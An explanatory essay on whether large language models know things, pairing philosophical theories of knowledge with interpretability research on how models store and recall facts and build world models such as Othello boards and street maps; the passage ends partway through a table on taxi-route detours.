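# Do large language models know things? Stored information compared with human knowledge

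## What a language model is, and what it means to know something

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and taxes. The answers are often right, and computer scientists write freely about a model's knowledge, the gaps in it and ways to edit it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what knowing is, and most think it takes more than a right answer. Whether a language model knows anything depends on what else knowing requires and on what happens inside the model when it produces an answer.

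### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the network computes the probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) that each entry on the list comes next. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Berlin". The program produces every answer one token at a time. It picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

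The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the units after it. The weights start out random. Training runs the network over existing text and, at each position, computes an error equal to −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) recounts the history of backpropagation. The error measures how well the model predicts text, whether or not the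 text is true, so correctly predicting a common falsehood lowers it just as well. Models produce truths as often as they do because much of what people write is true, and because getting the facts right helps to predict what a careful writer will put next.

The developer fixes the weights when training ends, and ordinary conversation does not change them. What a user types goes into the context window, the text that the network can take in at one time, which in some current systems is as long as several novels. An answer can therefore draw on information stored in the weights during training and on information in the context window. The information in the context window is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it.

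Before release, developers usually train the model further. They may ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the model's weights towards answers that score well. Alternatively, they may use a program to check the final number in a mathematics problem, run code against a set of tests, or pass a proof to a proof checker. Human raters can prefer a fluent but wrong answer to a clumsy but correct one. Automatic checks reward correct answers, but only in subjects where a program can identify them.

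Most people never use a language model on its own. They use a product that combines the model with software that can search the web, run code, open files, accept images and keep notes between conversations. The answer to what "it" knows can therefore depend on whether "it" means the model or the product. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how training shapes what models assert, gives the example of a system that tells a customer which day a package will arrive. Without access to tracking data, the claim is unjustified, even if the package arrives that day. If the same model were connected to the courier's database, it would have good grounds for the claim.

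### Justified true belief, and Gettier's objection

The verb "know" has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes knowing that Alyssa is a musician, knowing how to ride a bicycle, and knowing Alyssa, which philosophers call knowledge by acquaintance. Philosophers dispute how the first two are related. A language model can write excellent instructions for cycling but cannot cycle, though it would be odd to deny that it has some skill at writing German. The debate about language models, like the theories below, is mostly about knowing that something is true.

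The usual starting point is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they have a justification for believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If someone flips a coin, feels sure for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, they did not know that it would.

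The second condition, belief, is the first that is hard to apply to a language model. *The Polite Liar* denies that models have beliefs at all, but proposes judging their outputs as knowledge claims anyway. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) instead treated models' confidence as their degree of belief and tested whether it followed the rules of probability. The models were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, though it should have left it unchanged. These results give reason to doubt that the models' confidence was a coherent degree of belief, though people would also make errors on such a test.

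Knowing may not require belief. Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who thinks he has forgotten his English history and is only guessing, but who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert tacitly believes it, or that he doesn't know it. Some philosophers also recognise a weaker sense of "know" in which true belief is enough. For example, a teacher who is asked how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria counts the pupils who answer "Vienna" and does not ask for their reasons.

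The classic attack on the three conditions is *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), which describes two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without knowing it, has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because his grounds have nothing to do with what makes it true.

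Philosophers spent decades looking for a fourth condition that would rule out such cases. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that no added condition would work if a false belief could also meet it, because one could start with a justified false belief that meets the condition and change the story so that the belief is true by luck.

### Reliability, reflection and information

One reaction was to look at how a belief came about instead of the reasons a person can give for it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He proposed that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Memory and reasoning depend on their inputs, so they are only required to produce mostly true beliefs when those inputs are true. The believer need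 not be able to state a justification, so someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence may still be justified in believing it.

This view, reliabilism, seems to allow that machines can know things. But it has a problem that Goldman himself pointed out and that is acute for a language model. Whether a process is reliable depends on how broadly or narrowly it is described. The answer "Berlin" is an instance of both "answering whatever people ask", which may be unreliable, and "naming the capitals of large countries", which may be nearly perfect. A reliable process can also produce a true belief by luck. In a well-known case, Henry drives through a county full of barn façades and happens to look at the one real barn. His eyesight is reliable, but most people still hesitate to say he knows he is seeing a barn.

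Another objection is that reliability alone may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells an example by Laurence BonJour in which a man called Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable source, but he is aware of no reason to hold it.

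Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa compares it with archery, where a shot is apt if it hits the target through the archer's skill. A skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and a second blows back is not apt. Reflective knowledge adds a competent view of one's own competence. In *Reflective Knowledge*, a review of Sosa's book of the same name, Schmitt explains why Sosa adds the second grade: something is missing if a person has animal knowledge that p but, when asked whether they know it, can only answer "maybe".

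According to Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, the second grade requires people to judge their risk of being wrong when they affirm something, by considering their skill at such questions, their current condition and their situation. This judgment may be quick and even subconscious. Sosa holds that most daily trust in memory and in other people is rightly unreflective, but that a law court, a laboratory or a doctor's office calls for more reflection. Hila applies a similar distinction to language models and concludes that they have reliability without reflection, since they pass on information whose grounds other people established. This fairly describes a model reciting the capital of Germany, but it fits less easily when a model derives a result that nobody had established.

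Fred Dretske wanted a theory on which a frog or a dog could know things, and he based it on information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he defines the information in a signal as the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends, and perceptual knowledge as an internal state that such information has produced. His exact definition is strict. A signal carries the information that s is F, for a given receiver, if the probability that s is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that background knowledge alone. A working fuel gauge can meet this standard. A false sentence carries no information that things are as it describes, and even a true sentence by a fallible writer will seldom raise the probability to 1. Computer scientists use "information" far more loosely, for any stored content, true or false, so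 a model full of information in their sense may hold much less in Dretske's.

Timothy Williamson instead concluded from the failed analyses that knowledge is basic, and that philosophers should use it to explain evidence and belief rather than define it in terms of them. Williamson still accepts that only truths can be known, and describes knowledge as the most general mental state whose content must be true. On this view, whether a language model knows anything depends first on whether it has mental states of that kind.

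### Five definitions for a machine

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions that a model could meet or fail. Its worked test is whether platypuses are mammals, but the conditions apply equally to the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

| Account, and the philosopher they credit | Condition on the model | In the case of Berlin |
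| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true; the model gives high confidence to p and to whatever follows from p, and to nothing that implies p is false | It favours Berlin over other cities, accepts that Germany has a capital, and nowhere favours Hamburg |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model has high confidence in it, and there is a rationale that people can at least partly inspect | The answer traces back to training text that states the fact, or follows from sound steps |
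| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Some component holds the fact as known; on the crudest reading, the model need only output it |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, the model has high confidence in it, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of that confidence | The answer does not come from a guess that the most often mentioned German city must be the capital |
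| Predictive success (Austin) | The model probably meets the first account's condition for p and for relevant consequences of p | It mostly gets related matters right too, such as which city is the seat of the German head of state |

Much research on models uses a weaker test than any of these except the crudest reading of the third. If a model correctly completes "The capital of Germany is", the researchers credit it with knowing the fact. Fierro and colleagues object that a model may complete that sentence with Berlin and a reworded version with Hamburg. Today's strongest models are unlikely to make this mistake with such a well-known fact, but the objection holds for obscure ones.

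Some of the translations are questionable. No human could meet the first if it is taken literally, because every theorem of mathematics follows from any proposition. By that standard, nobody knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The third has little to do with Williamson's view, because a "knowledge bank" could contain errors, whereas for Williamson only truths can be known. Nozick's best-known condition on knowledge was a different one, that S would not believe p if p were false. A model may do rather well by that standard. If Germany had kept its capital in Bonn after reunification, the training text would have given Bonn as the capital, and so would the model. Most epistemologists have since abandoned Nozick's condition, for reasons unrelated to machines.

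Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers about these accounts of knowledge, recruiting them through mailing lists and contacts. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular account among philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, and tied with justified true belief among computer scientists, at 57%. It is also the account for which Fierro and colleagues say it is an open question how to test a model. On plain true belief, 52% of computer scientists agreed and 49% of philosophers disagreed. The "knowledge bank" account was rejected by 84% of philosophers, but this is weak evidence of how they regard Williamson, given how the paper translated his account.

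On the main question the answers were these:

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The groups were small and self-selected, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The answers about "now" also concern the models of 2024. Still, the philosophers' doubts do not seem to come from a belief that only humans can know things, since only 22% of them denied that non-human entities can. But that question also covered animals, which perceive their surroundings and can be hurt by misjudging them.

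Thin knowledge, at one end of the range, is true information that a system stores, can retrieve and uses to guide what it does. Deep knowledge, at the other end, also requires someone who perceives, remembers, has something at stake and can be corrected by others. The theories above fall between the two, and they disagree about which conditions are part of knowing and which merely accompany it in humans. Which of these conditions does stored information meet?

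## How a model stores a fact and gets it back

A model has no copy of its training text to search, so when it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the fact must come from its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Since about 2020 they have worked out much of how models recall facts from their weights, mostly in small models that anyone can download.

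### From a name to a sport

Current language models are nearly all transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. If hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector for token i after layer l, then

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The term a comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The term m comes from the feed-forward part of the layer, also called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the final token's vector alone. Any information the model has about Michael Jordan must therefore reach the vector of the final token, "of", before it can affect the answer.

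Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies a basketball player, so the model has to combine them. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind traced how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, does this for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. The team kept only athletes for whom the model already gave the right sport a probability above one half. In the first two layers, attention combines the parts of the name at its last token. For two-token names, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The feed-forward parts of the next five layers turn this combination into a representation of the athlete. After these layers, a simple linear test on the vector identified the sport with about 90% accuracy. The test worked almost as well when the input was only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the text has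 mentioned sport. Much later, in layer 16, one attention head (one of many units that run in parallel) picks out the sport for use at the final token. When the team replaced everything from that point on with a linear classifier built from this head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

The same sequence appears with other kinds of fact. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and as many for the larger GPT-J. The vector at the last token of a subject's name pointed towards many related words, such as "football", "NFL" and "retired" for the quarterback Joe Montana. Switching off a run of early feed-forward parts in GPT-2 cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Information about the relation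 ("plays the sport of") reached the final token of the prompt before information about the subject did. Blocking attention from that token to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

Attention selects the answer as well as carrying it along, because the subject's vector holds many attributes and the sentence needs only one. On average, the right word ranked about 1,000th among the words the subject's vector favoured, and attention moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in 68% of GPT-2's predictions. In roughly a third of those cases, they also found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the answer, so the feed-forward parts are not the only place facts are stored.

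Recall is more complicated than this sequence, according to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024). The model adds up several independent contributions, each of which may be too weak to determine the answer alone. Some attention heads respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject. After "plays the sport of", they raise the probability of basketball, football and baseball alike, whoever the athlete is. Other contributions depend on the name, and for a basketball player they put basketball ahead. This helps explain why models often give a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another sport.

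### Keys, values and features

The feed-forward parts contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out constant terms, the output for an input vector x is

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a key, a pattern that the input x may match to some degree, and each vᵢ is the value that goes with it. The product x·kᵢ measures the match. In the simplest case, the function f replaces negative numbers with zero, so a pair whose key doesn't match adds nothing. The layer adds up the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the input.

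*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes the constant terms in its version of the formula. These terms can make a key-value pair respond to a full name but not to either part alone. Suppose a key gives a match of 1 when the vector contains only one of "Michael" and "Jordan", and 2 when it contains both. Adding a constant of −1 changes these results to 0 and 1. The pair then responds to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Phelps or the country of Jordan, and its value can push the vector towards "basketball".

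Real keys are seldom this neat. Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and showed annotators the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly about wording, such as passages that end in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often about topics, such as television shows. But a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual pair. The comparison with a lookup table is therefore only partly right, because a fact usually depends on many pairs and each pair contributes to many facts.

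A vector's contents are better described in terms of features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that stand for entities or properties. If a feature's direction d has length 1, then h·d gives the strength of that feature in the vector h. One vector can be strong in many features at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a text about the Matterhorn that activates features for tallness, symmetry and peaks together. They describe the feed-forward part as a switchboard between features: when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the weights also activate "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937".

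A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, far too few for everything a model has information about. Models seem to get around this limit through superposition, which means using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n, but they interfere with each other. Two directions 88 degrees apart overlap by cos 88°, or about 0.035, so fully activating one produces a faint false activation of the other. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once, and a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom activates the features for quantum physics. Functions such as f also remove many of the faint signals.

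Superposition makes features hard to find because no single unit in the network corresponds to one feature. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few items in a very long list. Researchers then read the passages that activate an item and give it a label. Beckmann and Queloz report an ongoing dispute over whether these items are the model's own features. Some concepts are split across several items, and some items may be statistical artefacts. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is a hypothesis about what the item does, and one way to test it is to change the item's strength and see how the output changes.

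### Changing the state to change the answer

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. They used a technique called steering, fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model, when asked about its physical form, then answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its own towers and cables. This result shows that the feature can change what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature ordinarily does, since no normal text produces a value that high.

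A more informative experiment replaces one intermediate step with another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Between the input and the answer they found a group of features for Texas, which the prompt does not mention. When they suppressed these features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model seems to have identified the state first and then its capital, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

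Activation patching does not require anyone to find or name features first. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. The third run had the same noise, except that they restored one internal state to its value from the first run. The effect of that state is

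IE = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the contribution of the feed-forward parts or of attention at that token, the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. This agrees well with the athlete study. The model retrieves facts about a subject at the end of its name, mainly through feed-forward parts, and attention then uses them at the end of the sentence.

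They then tried to rewrite a fact. In their method, ROME, a weight matrix W in one middle feed-forward part acts as a memory that returns the value v for the key k, so that Wk ≈ v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed its key, k\*, by averaging the model's activity at the end of the name after 50 short random passages. Next they searched for a value, v\*, that made "Paris" the likely answer while leaving the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" much as they were. The edited matrix is

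Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and Λ is set so that Ŵk\* = v\*. Of all the matrices that return the new value for the new key, Ŵ changes the other stored pairs least. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the original.

A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris would also expect to find it in France, and would stop recommending it to visitors to Seattle. Later tests showed that editing a fact in a model often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged, so the edit may not amount to a new belief. One possible reason is that the method changes the output for the key "Space Needle", while a question about the sights of Seattle starts from a different key, which the edit was designed to leave alone.

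Another difficulty is that patching, which is meant to find where a fact is stored, doesn't reliably show where editing will work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested several kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it, and found that patching results were very weak predictors of where edits succeeded. Edits also worked in layers where patching had not located the fact. This is partly unsurprising, since Meng and colleagues had guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. But an edit can also succeed by adding a new signal that masks the old one, so the old fact may still be in the weights. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can carry a fact, but not that the fact was there before. Experiments that block or restore the model's own activity don't have this particular weakness.

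### Stored but not recalled

Nearly all of this work starts from facts the model gets right. When a model gets a fact wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. Ordinary tests count both cases as errors. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two cases in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

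The researchers drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they gave the model the article up to the point where the club's name appears, then had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task. To test recall, they removed the article and asked two direct questions (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed ones (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To pass, the model had to be right more than half the time on all four. The remaining four questions were multiple-choice versions of these.

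Each model took the recall test with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that many current models write before they answer. The encoding test never allowed thinking, since a model might then work out a fact that it had not stored. With eight attempts per question, the study collected more than four million responses. It sorted every fact into one of five profiles for each model:

| Profile | Encoded? | Answers all four questions? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
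| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 36.2% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 8.6% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | about 1% | about 1% | under 1% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1% | about 4% | about 1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Size mainly helped with storage. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while the share of facts that the models encoded but could not recall directly grew to about 40%. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a shorter account of the study by two of its researchers, concludes that models may now gain more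 accuracy from better use of stored facts than from more size or data.

The gap between encoding and recall is partly a result of how the study defines them. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact, but must answer all four questions correctly to count as recalling it. The encoding tasks also supply a passage from the article, which could help a model to guess, though the study filtered out facts that looked guessable. The strict definition of recall can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 83% of the facts it had encoded even on the direct questions alone, which ask about a fact in its original direction. The high encoding rates apply to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, so they are weak evidence about facts that appear once in an obscure document.

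Recall was worst for rare facts. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 90.7% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% in the popular group but only 52.9% in the rare one. The strongest models in this study had most of the rare facts in their weights, whereas earlier researchers had mostly taken errors about obscure subjects as a sign that models lacked the capacity to store them. The exact phrasing of a question made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons that Calderon and colleagues ran.

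### The reversal curse

Reversed questions were the other weak point. Berglund and colleagues had named this problem the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot give A when asked about B. In the athlete and Space Needle experiments, retrieval began from the subject's name, and that mechanism does not necessarily work in reverse. The problem has become much milder, at least for facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 directly recalled 74% of its encoded facts when the question was reversed, compared with 83% when it was not.

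In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The result does not establish this, because a model with a link in only one direction could also answer correctly. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, and check whether the club matches. The result does show that the information is present and that a suitable cue makes it usable.

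Thinking may work partly by producing such cues. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with at most a fifth of those they had not encoded. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It shrank GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two, and its gap between popular and rare facts from about 25 points to 14.5. Recall is the simpler explanation for most of the recovered answers, because these questions need only a single stored fact. But the models could instead have derived the answers from related facts. That could also explain why they recovered fewer of the facts they had not encoded, since a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to derive it.

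People have similar trouble. Someone may be sure they know an actor's name, fail to recall it, and then remember it a minute later by thinking through the actor's films. They may also immediately recognise a name they could not recall. People would usually still say that this person knows the name. The person would not meet this study's standard, which counts a fact as known only if a model can produce it in answer to every version of the question.

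In 2025, Zorik Gekhman, who also worked on the Wikipedia study, and other colleagues argued from models' internal states that models hold facts they fail to express in their answers. They called this hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of it may be ordinary encoded information that the model can express in the right context. Even thin knowledge requires that a model "can retrieve" a fact, but if this suggestion is right, whether it can depends on the question, the surrounding text and how much the model writes before it answers.

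## When stored facts become a model of a domain

A language model may recall every fact it has stored about a city and still have nothing like a map of it. It may give the right directions from the station to the museum and from the museum to the park, but be unable to work out the way from the park back to the station. Researchers therefore ask whether a network has a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of some part of the world and supports prediction. A network with a world model of the city can answer questions whose answers it never stored, which gives more reason to say that it knows the city and not just facts about it.

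### A list, a shortcut and a map

Consider a town with six junctions, where north is up and the lines are streets:

```
A — B — C
|   |   |
D — E — F
```

A list of facts would contain a route for each of the 30 possible trips from one junction to another, such as "from D to C: east, east, north". A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers without keeping track of the layout. For example, a driver can reach C from any other junction by going east until the street ends and then north until the street ends.

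A map gives each junction a position. Let φ(D) = (0, 0), φ(E) = (1, 0) and φ(F) = (2, 0), and let A, B and C be (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Each move also has a counterpart: east is v = (1, 0), north is v = (0, 1), and west and south are their negatives. Whenever a move m takes a driver from junction x to junction y,

φ(y) = φ(x) + vₘ

A mapping with this property preserves structure, because arithmetic on the positions matches driving in the town. For example, φ(C) − φ(D) = (2, 1), so every route from D to C covers a net two blocks east and one block north.

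Suppose roadworks close the street between E and F. The listed route from D to C no longer works. A driver who follows the shortcut goes east to E, where the street now ends, turns north to B and stops one block short. A driver with the map need only delete that street and look for another path, such as D, E, B, C. All three methods worked perfectly before the roadworks, so a test on ordinary trips would not have told them apart.

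*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions for having a model of a domain from the philosophical literature on representation: a network's internal states must share the structure of the domain, and the network must use that structure to produce its output.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts contained only moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the network received neither the board nor the rules. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the whole line, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds a square. The network still produced legal moves reliably, even in games that began with C5. The team had left these games, about a quarter of all possible games,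 out of the training data.

Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers looked for the board inside the network. They used probes, which are small programs trained to read a property from a network's activity. Linear probes, the simplest kind, did badly at reading whether discs were black or white. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complex probe may compute much of the answer itself. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then trained linear probes to read discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and these recovered every square almost perfectly. Both teams also edited the internal board. When they flipped the internal representation of a disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. The network was therefore using the representation to choose its moves.

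It is less clear how much of the board the network needs. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) pointed out that most of an Othello board can be worked out from the set of legal moves, so a network that kept only what it needed to choose legal moves would pass the same probing test. When they had language models plan how to move objects between containers, the successful models mostly kept information relevant to the goal and dropped the rest of the scene. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they retrained an Othello network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The editing experiments still show that Othello-GPT has an internal board, though it may be only as accurate as the rules about legal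 moves require.

### From memorised sums to a rule

In a second experiment, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tracked a network as it replaced a list of answers with a rule. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, so 3 + 4 wraps around to 2. The researchers used a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and trained the network on only some of them.

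The network soon memorised the training sums, getting every one right but doing badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Switching off parts of the network at different stages of training showed that the change had been more gradual than the jump in accuracy. A general method had formed while the memorised sums were still in place. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised sums, and networks trained without it did not grok.

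The method turns numbers into rotations. With a modulus of 5, each step is a fifth of a circle, or 72°. The number 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Together they make 504°, which is one full turn and 144°, the angle for 2. The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the school formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

In this example, that gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The right answer is 0° from the sum, so it scores 1.

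With a modulus of 113, one circle is not enough, because an answer that is off by one differs by only about 3° and scores 0.998. The network therefore does the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. Two circles show why this helps with a modulus of 5:

| Candidate for 3 + 4 | Score at 72° a step | Score at 144° a step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
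| 1 or 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The real network used five such circles. It had learned something that gives the right answer for sums that were not in its training data, which a longer list of memorised sums could not have done. But addition was the network's only task, and that whole domain follows from one rule, unlike cities or legal systems.

### The taxi network and its map

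Large language models hold some geography in map-like form. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark projected a model's internal vectors onto a suitable plane and found a map of the world. Beckmann and Queloz cite the same work for features that represent time. Such a map could just be a stored latitude and longitude for each place, and its existence does not show that the model uses it to plan a journey.

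The most discussed test of a map's use is *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Vafa and colleagues trained three transformers from scratch on taxi journeys through Manhattan, which they represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. All three did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

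The team then drew the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips were not a sufficient explanation, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They also tested detours, by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

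| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

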